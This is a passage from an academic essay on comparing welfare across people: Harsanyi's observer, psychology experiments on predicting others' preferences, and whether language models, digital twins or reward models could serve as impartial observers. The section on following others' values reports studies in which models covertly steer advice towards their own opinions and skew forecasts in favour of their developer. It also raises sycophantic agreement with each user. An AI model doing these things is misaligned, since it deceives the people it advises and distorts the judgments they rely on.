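for every situation p and every feasible amount t.

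For preferences over lotteries, we can use a small shift in probability as the unit. Ana and Ben both prefer y to a lottery that gives x with probability 0.44 and z otherwise, so both gain when we move probability from x and z, in those proportions, to y. On the scales in Carl's table, a complete switch from the lottery to y is worth 0.04 to Ana and 0.08 to Ben. If we count the switch as an equal gain for both, we have to double Ana's numbers relative to Ben's, and the totals become 22 for x, 16 for y and 11 for z.

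If the lottery gives x with probability 0.43 instead, both still prefer y, but the switch is now worth 0.13 to Ana and 0.01 to Ben. We must then multiply Ben's numbers by 13, and the totals are 36 for x, 83 for y and 118 for z. This tiny change in the unit reverses the whole ranking, and Ana's and Ben's preferences give us no reason to choose one unit over the other.

Suppose a disastrous policy would leave both people at 0. We can then define a different kind of unit, one that multiplies the probability of every other outcome by the same factor and takes the difference from the probability of disaster. The matching utilities are the logarithms of expected utilities. Adding logarithms produces the same ranking as multiplying the original numbers, which gives 20 for x, 30 for y and 9 for z. This is the Nash social welfare function, named after the mathematician John Nash. It puts y first,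 and doubling all of Ben's numbers doesn't change the ranking. But someone who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions can't use it, because it ranks a coin toss between x and z (5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25) above both x and z.

Caradonna and Raines prove that, for a sufficiently varied group of people, these two kinds of unit and mixtures of them are the only possibilities. Square roots, for example, are ruled out. Suppose that Max's expected utility is always the average of Ana's and Ben's, and that under z Ana is at 1, Ben at 9 and Max at 5. A small change that raised the square root of everyone's utility equally would raise their utilities in proportion to those square roots, which are 1 for Ana, 3 for Ben and about 2.24 for Max. But Max's rise must be the average of the other two, which would be 2 on the same scale. The vNM numbers avoid this conflict, because equal rises for Ana and Ben give Max the same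 rise. Logarithms avoid it too, because they require rises in proportion to utility, and rises of 1 for Ana and 9 for Ben give Max a rise of 5. Without Max, square roots would also have a common unit, so we learn little from the result about a society of two.

This weakens Weymark's claim that nothing distinguishes vNM functions from the alternatives. But it supports Harsanyi less than it may appear to, because logarithms work equally well and there are many units of each kind. A common unit also need not measure welfare.

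### Facts, words and policies

Part of the dispute is factual. If happiness turned out to depend on how fast certain neurons fire, researchers could test whether people's choices between lotteries track that rate. A hedonist who accepted the rate as the measure of welfare would then have evidence for or against Harsanyi. Nobody has such a measure yet, and someone who doesn't identify welfare with happiness would have no reason to accept this one.

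Greaves is probably right that much of the remaining dispute is about what "welfare" means. But people who use the word differently may also want different policies, and we can find out by asking them about t and the coin toss. Suppose a follower of Sen says welfare is the square root of vNM utility, but agrees that t and the toss are equally good and that the toss lies between x and z. If she also gives Ana and Ben the same weights as Carl does, she will rank every policy as he does, and Harsanyi's complaint about disguise is fair. If she instead thinks t is better than the toss because t is certain to avoid a very unequal result, she disagrees with Carl about what the government should do, and they would still disagree if they defined welfare the same way.

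## Testing how well people imagine another person's position

Even if vNM utility is the right measure of welfare, an observer still has to estimate it accurately. Carl must work out how Ana and Ben rank the policies, set his own tastes aside, and judge lives he has never lived. Psychologists and economists have tested all three abilities, mostly without extended preferences in mind.

### Imagining and asking

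*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether trying to take another person's perspective helps people understand that person. The tasks ranged from reading emotions in faces to predicting which activities a spouse would enjoy. Telling people to take the other person's perspective did not consistently make them more accurate and, if anything, made them less accurate. When the researchers described tests like these to 336 people online, about 68 percent predicted that people given this instruction would do better than people given none.

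The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the time asking their partner about all or half of the questions, and a control group used whatever strategy they liked.

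| Preparation | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the questions | 1.15 to 1.21 | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asking about all of them | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would produce about three correct answers, so the people who imagined their partner's day did only slightly better than chance. They thought they had answered more than three times as many questions correctly as they actually had. Asking the partner helped only with the questions the couple had discussed.

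Eyal and colleagues suggest that imagining someone's perspective makes people rely less on their own views, but gives them nothing more accurate to use instead. In an earlier study by Hoch, spouses would have predicted their partner's views more accurately if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them about everything. *Through a Looking Glass, Darkly*, a review of research on understanding other minds, also recommends getting the other person's perspective directly.

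This counts against Harsanyi's advice to imagine each position while putting aside one's own attitudes, at least as a way of filling in Ana's column. Carl would do better to ask her. But the couples were predicting answers that their partners knew. Ana can tell Carl how she feels about x and y, but she has no special knowledge of whether being Ana under y is better than being Ben under y. Asking therefore helps most with comparisons that the acceptance principle already leaves to Ana and Ben.

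### Thirst, cold and coffee mugs

What people imagine also depends on how they feel at the time. In 2003, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym whether hikers lost without food or water would be bothered more by thirst or by hunger. People who had just exercised were more likely to say thirst than people who were about to start.

Bownds (2012), in *we dont project our visceral states*, reports two similar experiments. People standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated how much thirst bothered others. Both effects disappeared when the other person held opposing political views. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found that people projected their thirst more when they hadn't been able to quench it, and that projection also depended on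 how similar they felt to the other person.

The effect of similarity is a particular problem for comparisons. If Carl is thirsty and shares Ana's politics but not Ben's, he may exaggerate only Ana's thirst. If he exaggerated everyone's thirst equally, some of the error would cancel out when he compared Ana with Ben.

Ownership has a similar effect. People usually demand more to give up a coffee mug than others would pay for one. Van Boven, David Dunning and Loewenstein found in 2000 that owners overestimated what buyers would pay, while buyers underestimated what owners would demand. An observer who has never owned what Ana stands to lose may therefore underestimate her loss.

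### Judging life on dialysis

Healthy people tend to rate life with a serious illness lower than patients do. In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people put it at 0.39. If 0 means being dead and 1 means full health, keeping a dialysis patient alive for a year is worth 0.56 by the patients' ratings and 0.39 by healthy people's. Sparing someone a year of dialysis is worth 0.44 and 0.61 respectively. A health service choosing between the two would keep the patient alive if it used the patients' ratings, and spare someone dialysis if it used healthy people's.

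Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested whether healthy people underestimate how well patients adapt. They gave pocket computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. For a week, the devices beeped at random times, prompting people to rate their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times.

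| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Imagined mood on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined mood without kidney disease | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The difference in average mood was not statistically significant, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 0.23. Yet the healthy people expected dialysis to make their average mood unpleasant. The patients also misjudged the effect of their illness. They thought they would have been much happier without it, although the healthy people were hardly happier than the patients.

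Only about a third of the patients the researchers approached agreed to take part, so the participants might have been unusually cheerful. But this is less likely because patients who declined rated their typical mood at 0.74 on average in a short questionnaire.

A more serious worry is that the two groups used the scale differently. After years of illness, a patient might call a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it. In related studies, the gap between patients' and other people's ratings was larger when the scale's points were clearly defined, and it persisted on scales designed to prevent such shifts. Using "very pleasant" more generously also seems unlikely, by itself, to move a rating from below neutral to above it. But patients might have changed what they count as neutral too. This is a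 practical version of the dispute between Carl and Dina.

Mood may also leave out much of what matters, such as meaning, achievement and identity, which the researchers mention. A patient could be as cheerful as anyone and still strongly prefer to be healthy. But if that preference rests on a mistaken belief about mood, Harsanyi's observer would have to correct it.

A mistake about one life can affect the whole comparison. Suppose Ben would need dialysis under x, and Carl rated this position 2 when he should have rated it 5.5. If being Ben under z stays at 9, Ben's own lottery answer implies that being Ben under y rises from 6 to 7.5. The totals become 15.5 for x, 12.5 for y and 10 for z. The worst-off position under x is now better than the one under y, so x replaces y as the best option under leximin.

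The healthy people also disagreed with one another. The published standard error implies that their estimates of mood on dialysis had a standard deviation of nearly 0.8. Estimates one standard deviation above and below the average would be about 0.4 and −1.2. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how they would cope, because they were imagining themselves on dialysis.

### Choosing for others by one's own standards

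The acceptance principle requires Carl to rank Ben's positions as Ben does. Experiments on paternalism provide indirect evidence about whether people do this. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2020), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels had 303 people in Cologne decide which payments would be available to another participant. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €3 that day and €10 in six months; or €5 that day and €1 in six months. The deciders gained nothing from restricting the menu and could send advice instead, but they withheld the least patient option about 33 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the most patient option.

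Deciders who were more patient in choices for themselves imposed more patience on others. About 38 percent of the deciders never withheld anything, but when the researchers required everyone to pick a single option for the other person, these deciders also tended to favour their own level of patience. Across the whole group, the most patient people chose about €1.66 less immediate money for the other person than the least patient did. The deciders who never withheld anything resemble Quinn, who accepted that the choice of meal was Petra's but still preferred being Petra and eating fish.

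These people mostly didn't know what the other participant wanted, and wrongly assumed that others' choices would resemble their own. When they had some information, they took it into account, allowing less immediate money to impatient people who regretted their impatience than to those who were happy with it.

Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tested how people decide for someone else when they know exactly what that person would want. The choice was between €15 for certain and an 80 percent chance of €20. The recipient didn't know the odds, but each of the 600 deciders learned which option the recipient would have chosen with full information. Of these, 188 imposed an option. In a model of their decisions, they gave their own preference a weight of 0.43, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Someone who fully accepted the recipient's preference would give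 their own a weight of zero.

In 23 of these cases, both people preferred the lottery, yet the decider imposed the €15 in 11 of them. Grossmann suggests people may fear regret or guilt if a lottery they impose turns out badly. If so, a decider could believe the lottery was better for the recipient and still avoid imposing it. The experiment shows that people don't reliably act on someone else's preferences, but they might still accept those preferences when judging that person's welfare.

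In a more direct test, we would tell observers how Ana and Ben rank their own positions, including lotteries, and then ask which positions the observers themselves would rather be in. We could check whether each observer followed Ana's and Ben's rankings, and how much observers disagreed when comparing the two people. *I Choose For You* (2026) already uses part of this method. Participants choose between a 50 percent chance of $20 for a stranger and various certain amounts. The amount at which they switch shows how they value the lottery on the stranger's behalf. Comparing that amount with the stranger's own switching point would test whether participants had adopted the stranger's attitude to risk.

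Observers also have to judge how much people care about one another. In the experiment in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), people alternated between making choices and predicting other people's. The predictors correctly expected self-interest to outweigh altruism, but they underestimated by how much. A third of the people making choices had negative altruism scores, which *Inferring Hidden Motives* interprets as spite or sadism. Harsanyi's observer would have to detect such preferences, because he is supposed to exclude them when ranking policies.

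### Choosing behind a veil in the laboratory

Other experiments test what people choose when they don't know which position they will occupy. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes a well-known one by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. Their experiment involved 34 groups of five students and four rules for distributing income: maximise the average, maximise the lowest income, maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom.

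The students practised by choosing a rule and then being randomly assigned to one of five income classes, with chances of 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 percent. Each group then discussed the rules and, without knowing the exact incomes, chose one that would determine its members' actual pay. In these experiments, most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

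Most people, then, neither followed maximin nor simply maximised average income. This doesn't refute Harsanyi, who wanted to average utility, not money. The observer with square-root utility also gave up some average income for a better minimum when choosing between economies. Strictly, a fixed minimum that no gain can outweigh doesn't fit expected utility theory, but a very cautious observer might make many of the same choices.

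These students were also closer to Vickrey's observer than to Harsanyi's, because they could judge every income by their own tastes.

Later experiments tried to separate dislike of risk from concern for equality. In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, people chose more equal distributions behind the veil than when they knew their position, but only a minority followed maximin. Men chose more equal distributions mostly to insure themselves, while women also cared about equality for its own sake. Bjerk (2016), in *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, likewise found that most people supported redistribution mainly as insurance against bad luck. Harsanyi's argument can account for the insurance motive, but someone who dislikes inequality in itself will not evaluate a society only as a gamble over the positions in it.

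In a more recent experiment, *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), people chose between distributions of life satisfaction instead of income. They tended to avoid inequality whatever their politics, and we can't explain this by saying that money matters less to the rich. But Sen's problem with vNM utility also applies here, because we can't tell from the choices alone whether people disliked risking their welfare or thought that a step from 4 to 6 is a bigger improvement than a step from 6 to 8. Only the second explanation is consistent with judging distributions by their average welfare.

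### Experiences that cannot be imagined in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach us things we can't learn in any other way, and that some of these also change what we care about. One of her examples is becoming a vampire. Vampires may say they love it, but a human can't know what it is like, and the vampires may love it because becoming one changed what they care about. She thinks that having a first child can be similar. If she is right, we can't judge how good such experiences would be by imagining them.

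We could rely on what other people say about the experience. Paul replies that someone who chooses only by such reports is no longer deciding by their own view of what their life would be like. This is a reasonable concern for a person deciding whether to have a child, but it matters less for Carl, because he is judging Ana's life and, under the acceptance principle, should already defer to her about it.

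Paul's argument is more troubling when Carl compares Ana with Ben. Suppose Ana has been deaf from birth and Ben can hear. Each can describe only their own life from experience. Someone who became deaf at forty has experienced both hearing and deafness, but hasn't lived a life like Ana's, because Ana never had hearing to lose.

Some of these difficulties are practical. Healthy people could correct their picture of dialysis by looking at patients' mood reports, without getting better at imagining it. Paul describes a limit in principle on what we can imagine, but we can partly get around it by listening to people who have had the experience. More information may not help at all when observers disagree about what matters, as Olga and Neil did about their careers.

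### How to make a comparison

Carl should first ask Ana and Ben how they rank the policies and lotteries over them. He should ask about the specific matters at stake, because talking improved the couples' predictions only about the topics they had discussed.

The observer should also consult people who have lived both kinds of life, but he shouldn't rely only on their memories. Most of the dialysis patients had presumably once been healthy, and they still overestimated how happy good health would have made them. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with a colostomy lower than people who still had one. Recording how the same people feel before and after a change would be better, although they might use the scale differently afterwards.

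To compare Ana with Ben, Carl should get several observers to judge independently, including some who are unlike either of them, and then report the individual answers as well as the average. Suppose ten observers accept his numbers for Ben, but seven multiply his numbers for Ana by 0.9 and three multiply them by 0.7. The average multiplier is 0.84, which puts x first by total welfare. A government that saw only this average wouldn't know that three of the ten would put z first and x last.

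## Using an AI system as the observer

A government can't interview millions of people about every policy the way Carl can interview Ana and Ben. But very many people already talk with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and these models can answer questions in the role of a particular person. Perhaps a model could fill in a table like Carl's for a whole country.

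Few authors have directly discussed an AI system as Harsanyi's observer. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) starts from Smith instead. *Justice After Identity* (2026) comes closer, treating Smith, Vickrey and Harsanyi as forerunners of Rawls and considering a language model as the chooser in the original position. A rich person reasoning behind a veil of ignorance still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. A model has no such history, so in principle it might behave more like Rawls's imagined chooser than a human would.

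An AI model has no position in society, which is an advantage in an observer, because it is neither Ana nor Ben nor a friend of either. But Harsanyi's observer also has to know what each person's life is like and prefer some lives to others. A model can get such preferences only from its training, and it learned from text by people who did have positions in society. It may therefore still favour some people over others.

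### Predicting what people want

A digital twin is a model that imitates a particular person. Researchers usually give it a record of what the person has said, ask it new questions, and compare its answers with the person's.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults from two-hour interviews. They first reported that the twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. In a 2026 revision, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, they give exact matches on 150 survey questions:

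| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best-informed twins closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently people repeat their own answers. But the extra information didn't help in games where people decided how to share or invest real money. In those games, the twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did, and behaved more like someone trying to earn as much as possible.

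Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people, whose digital twins were given their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 means a twin's answers perfectly matched the person's, the twins scored 0.748. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too, averaged about 0.20.

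*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how twins can score well while capturing little of what distinguishes one person from another. It splits each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's departure from that average. In all four datasets it examined, other people's average answer predicted a person's answer better than the twin did. When people answered the same questions twice, about 61 percent of the variation in their departures was stable. Most of this stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. Twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent, so asking people worked much better than imagining their answers, as it did with the couples in the previous section.

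Richer descriptions and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, helped little. These models are older than the one Park and colleagues used, so some of the difference between the studies may reflect progress. The choice of questions also matters. Ahn, Mao and Lee found that twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on ten questions about support for policies, compared with about 1 percent on 29 others. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey on 183 unseen questions. The best correlation was 0.59, much higher than Peng and colleagues found. The survey covers topics such as work, family and household equipment, so a twin may often be able to infer an unseen answer from one it has.

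Twins do better on policies, which is encouraging, but supporting a policy isn't the same as being better off under it. An observer who relied on average answers could still make a serious mistake. Suppose Carl's table is correct, but the twins give Ana and Ben the average of their two numbers. Then each of them gets 6 under x, 5.5 under y and 5 under z. The totals are still 12, 11 and 10, so a utilitarian would rank the options as before. But leximin would now choose x instead of y, because the averages hide the fact that Ben is at 2 under x.

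If an AI observer's errors are larger for some people than for others, its welfare totals can be wrong too. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors about Republicans and Black adults.

An observer's utilities also need to be consistent with one another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested models' estimates of how much flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms were worth to someone, in dollars. The estimates were inconsistent, because a single utility for each item did not explain the answers to every kind of question about it. Even consistent estimates could have been inaccurate. And if we used accurate estimates to compare people, we would be assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

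### Following someone else's values

The most relevant evidence on whether models would obey the acceptance principle comes from research on how they give advice.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) covers six models and five domains. The researchers made each model take a side on a question, then measured how much its responses varied with the user's stated position and with its own. When users asked for arguments for one side, the models argued for either side very well, with almost no trace of their own opinion. When users asked for advice, they covertly steered it towards their own opinions. So a model may be able to set its view aside but not do so unless the task requires it. It is probably safer to ask a model how Ben would rank x and y than to ask which would be better for him.

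A model's values can also affect its predictions. In *Value Leakage* (2026), users asked how likely it was that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years, and mentioned an investment they were considering. Claude models gave lower probabilities if the investment was in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was in OpenAI. An observer has to predict how x would affect Ben before ranking it, so the same bias could enter a comparison of welfare before the observer considers anyone's tastes.

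Some tastes are harder for models to adopt than others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that it is systematically harder to steer models towards values that conflict with their prosocial defaults, such as self-enhancement. If this holds outside the study's invented scenarios, a model might represent Olga, the academic, more faithfully than Neil, the banker who values high earnings, and so make a mistake in his column that it wouldn't make in hers. *Model vs. User* (2026) adds that models lean towards universalism and self-direction, and that the effects of steering them towards other values often fade or reverse during a conversation. These conversations were between language models, so the effects might differ with real users.

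A model that agreed with whoever was using it would cause another problem. Ana's view should settle how her own positions compare, but not whether she is better off than Ben. If each of them asked such a model who was worse off under y, Ana might get the answer "Ana" and Ben the answer "Ben".

### Two models that make the same predictions

Suppose that researchers overcome all these difficulties, and a company builds two models, each of which represents both Ana and Ben perfectly. The first contains Carl's table, and the second contains Dina's, in which Ana's numbers are halved.

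The two models rank the policies in opposite orders by total welfare. But the company could record every choice Ana and Ben ever make, including choices between lotteries, without finding any evidence for one model over the other.

The company might instead build one large model that predicts anyone's preferences from their traits. Like the function Harsanyi hoped for, the model would be the same for everybody. But traits are causes of preference here, so Broome's objection applies, and we can halve the output for people with Ana's traits without changing any prediction. Broome wasn't writing about AI, so this application is an inference, but his argument doesn't depend on how complicated the function is. Mongin likewise thought that a causal account of preferences yields a rule for society only with further, debatable claims, and that anyone who accepts those claims would do better to argue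 for an ethical view more directly.

We could ask a language model whether Ana is better off than Ben under y. It would probably give a sensible answer, because it has learned from many of people's written comparisons. But if those people disagreed as Carl and Dina do, the answer would depend on how much each side had written and on how the developers trained the model. In effect, the model would have combined many observers' rankings using weights that nobody deliberately chose.

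### How a reward model sets the scale

Developers already combine different people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, which gives every response a score that reflects these choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard statistical assumption, which is that people's choices are noisy, and that they pick the better response more reliably when the difference is larger. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone picks the option they prefer is

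1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)),

where d is the difference in utility for that person and τ measures how noisy their choices are.

Under Carl's table, with τ = 4 for both Ana and Ben, Ana's difference between x and y is 5, so she picks x about 78 percent of the time. Under Dina's table the difference is 2.5, but if we also halve Ana's noise to 2, she picks x just as often. Her choice probabilities for every other pair also stay the same, so the two tables still fit the same data. We can choose between them only by assuming something about noise, for example that it is equal for everyone. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes this assumption in its formal model, where each person has their own utilities but everyone has the same noise scale.

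Assuming that two people's choices are equally noisy is convenient for statistics, but here it also sets how their units of welfare compare. It implies that if Ana chooses more consistently than Ben, the options differ more for her than for him, though she might just be reading more carefully.

A standard reward model fits one set of scores to everyone's choices together, without recording who made which choice. The table shows how often the first policy in each pair is chosen if Ana and Ben compare every pair equally often. In the last column, Ben is twice as steady, so his τ falls from 4 to 2.

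| Pair | Ana picks the first | Ben picks the first | Both together | Both together, with a steadier Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | 78% | 27% | 52% | 45% |
| y or z | 73% | 32% | 53% | 46% |
| x or z | 90% | 15% | 53% | 47% |

At first the reward model ranks the policies x, y, z. If Ben chooses more consistently, it ranks them z, y, x, even though his order of preference hasn't changed and he is still equally likely to pick y or a gamble with a 4/7 chance of z and x otherwise. All the reward model's information about how much Ana and Ben care comes from their inconsistency, so if neither ever made a mistake, every pair would split exactly 50-50 and the model would score the three policies equally.

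One could defend equal noise by saying that a difference has the same size for two people if they notice it equally often. This resembles the proposal to count steps of happiness, and it gives more weight to people who notice finer differences. The resulting scores needn't be vNM utilities, because they depend on how consistently people choose rather than on which lotteries they accept.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the standard method as building a utility function for a "mythical" representative user. It measures the damage by dividing the best possible average utility by the average that the trained system achieves. If Carl's table is correct and the steadier Ben leads the reward model to choose z, this ratio is 6/5, or 1.2. But we can calculate it only if we already know how Ana's utility compares with Ben's.

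Modeling each person's preferences separately doesn't make their welfare comparable. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) fits each participant's preferences separately, but scales them all by a single precision parameter. On one dataset, some people ended up worse off under each of three ways of combining preferences, including a utilitarian one. Identifying the utilitarian option requires comparing people's welfare, but finding that someone is worse off doesn't, because that depends only on their own preferences.

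Researchers have tried to get more information from people, or to correct what they already have:

- *Ratings.* *PEBS* (2026) points out that some people stretch a scale from 0 to 100 and others compress it, so a pooled model fits an average rater who matches no actual person. It estimates a correction for each rater. But if Ben uses only the range from 40 to 60, he may be cautious with numbers or he may care less, and his ratings fit both explanations.
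- *Response times.* People tend to choose faster when they have a clear preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this to estimate the average strength of preference among people who differ. It also notes that a utilitarian criterion depends on assumptions about comparability. Ana may just be quicker at everything.
- *Longer rankings.* According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), when people differ, choices between two options can't reveal how preferences vary among them, and rankings of three or more are necessary. Longer rankings would tell us more about who wants what, but they wouldn't tell us whether Ana's choices are as noisy as Ben's.
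- *A fixed length.* *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns heart transplants, represents each person's values as a list of weights on features of an outcome. It rescales every list to the same length, averages the lists, and interprets the result as utilitarian welfare. Weights of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do weights of 30 and 40. Like structuralism, this rules out the possibility that one person cares more than another about everything at stake.

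Developers could at least say which comparison they are making. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists six possible assumptions about people's utilities. The weakest allow no comparisons between people, and the strongest lets us say that Bob is several times as satisfied as Alice. If developers did this, readers could see that Carl's table and equal noise were choices, and check whether a policy would still come first under different ones.

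### How models weigh different people's lives

A model might understand Ana and Ben equally well but give more weight to one person's welfare. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for such differences by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They fitted utilities to the choices and used them to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models develop coherent value systems as they get larger, and that different companies' models tend to converge on similar values.

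Later research supports the claim that the choices are coherent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted an average of about 94 percent of its other choices across seven newer models. But the paper also reported a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) had already found that the values models express when questioned correlate only weakly with the actions they favour in particular scenarios.

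A model may also have more than one set of values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model ranks countries differently depending on the context in which developers deploy it. A government that tested a model's impartiality in one setting would need to test it again before using the model in another.

Even a stable exchange rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model's choices imply a weight of 0.8 on Ana's numbers in Carl's table and 1 on Ben's. The model may disagree with Carl about welfare, estimating Ana's gain as smaller than he does, or it may fail to be impartial, using his numbers but giving her interests less weight. We could test for a failure of impartiality by swapping Ana's and Ben's numbers, tastes and circumstances, leaving only their names or nationalities in place. An impartial model's recommendation should not change. This test would not detect a bias against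 people with particular tastes, since the tastes move with the numbers.

### Representing people or asking them

Some authors want AI systems to represent people in collective decisions. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies social choice theory to simulated people. To simulate each person, the researchers give a small language model a real survey participant's age, politics, religion, income and other characteristics, sometimes with their earlier answers, and ask it to respond as that participant. Park and colleagues' results suggest that the earlier answers matter a great deal, since predictions from demographic facts alone were little better than always guessing the most common answer.

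*One Person, One Bot* (2025) discusses similar work by Gudiño and colleagues, who built simple twins from demographic facts and choices between pairs of policies. It notes that these twins fall far short of being able to represent someone politically, though a model with a long memory of conversations with its user might do better. Even a representative that knew Ana perfectly could tell the others only what she wants, so the representatives would still need a rule for weighing her wishes against Ben's.

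*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether AI systems should aim to combine everyone's preferences at all. It criticises the use of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to justify that aim, and argues that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. If Ana and Ben could agree on such a standard, nobody would need to compare their units of utility. They might still want to compare them while negotiating, for example to show that one of them was giving up too much.

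Part of the case for voting concerns how people's preferences are quantified. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that voters determine this for themselves, under a rule of one person, one vote, whereas an AI system would assign utilities in ways that people could hardly interpret. Everyone can see that a vote gives Ana's and Ben's preferences equal weight, but the reason for doing so has nothing to do with measuring welfare, so the vote doesn't show that Ana's gain equals Ben's loss. A vote also ignores how much people care. Ana and Ben would tie on every pair of policies, and in a larger group, many people with little at stake could outvote a few with a great deal to lose.

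*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help people deliberate before they vote, without replacing the safeguards of that process. It cites experiments on liquid democracy, a system in which citizens can pass their votes to people they trust. Delegation did worse than both having everyone vote and letting people abstain, partly because participants found it hard to judge who would make a good delegate. People might find it at least as hard to judge an AI delegate, especially if it covertly steers its advice.

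An AI system could still do much of the interviewing that Carl has no time for. In Park and colleagues' study, an AI interviewer conducted all the interviews and asked follow-up questions based on people's answers. When the researchers removed a random 80 percent of each transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so for some purposes much shorter interviews might be enough. An AI interviewer could ask Ana and Ben how they rank the policies and which lotteries they would accept. It could also ask many people to compare the two positions, and publish each person's answer without choosing a common scale for the answers.
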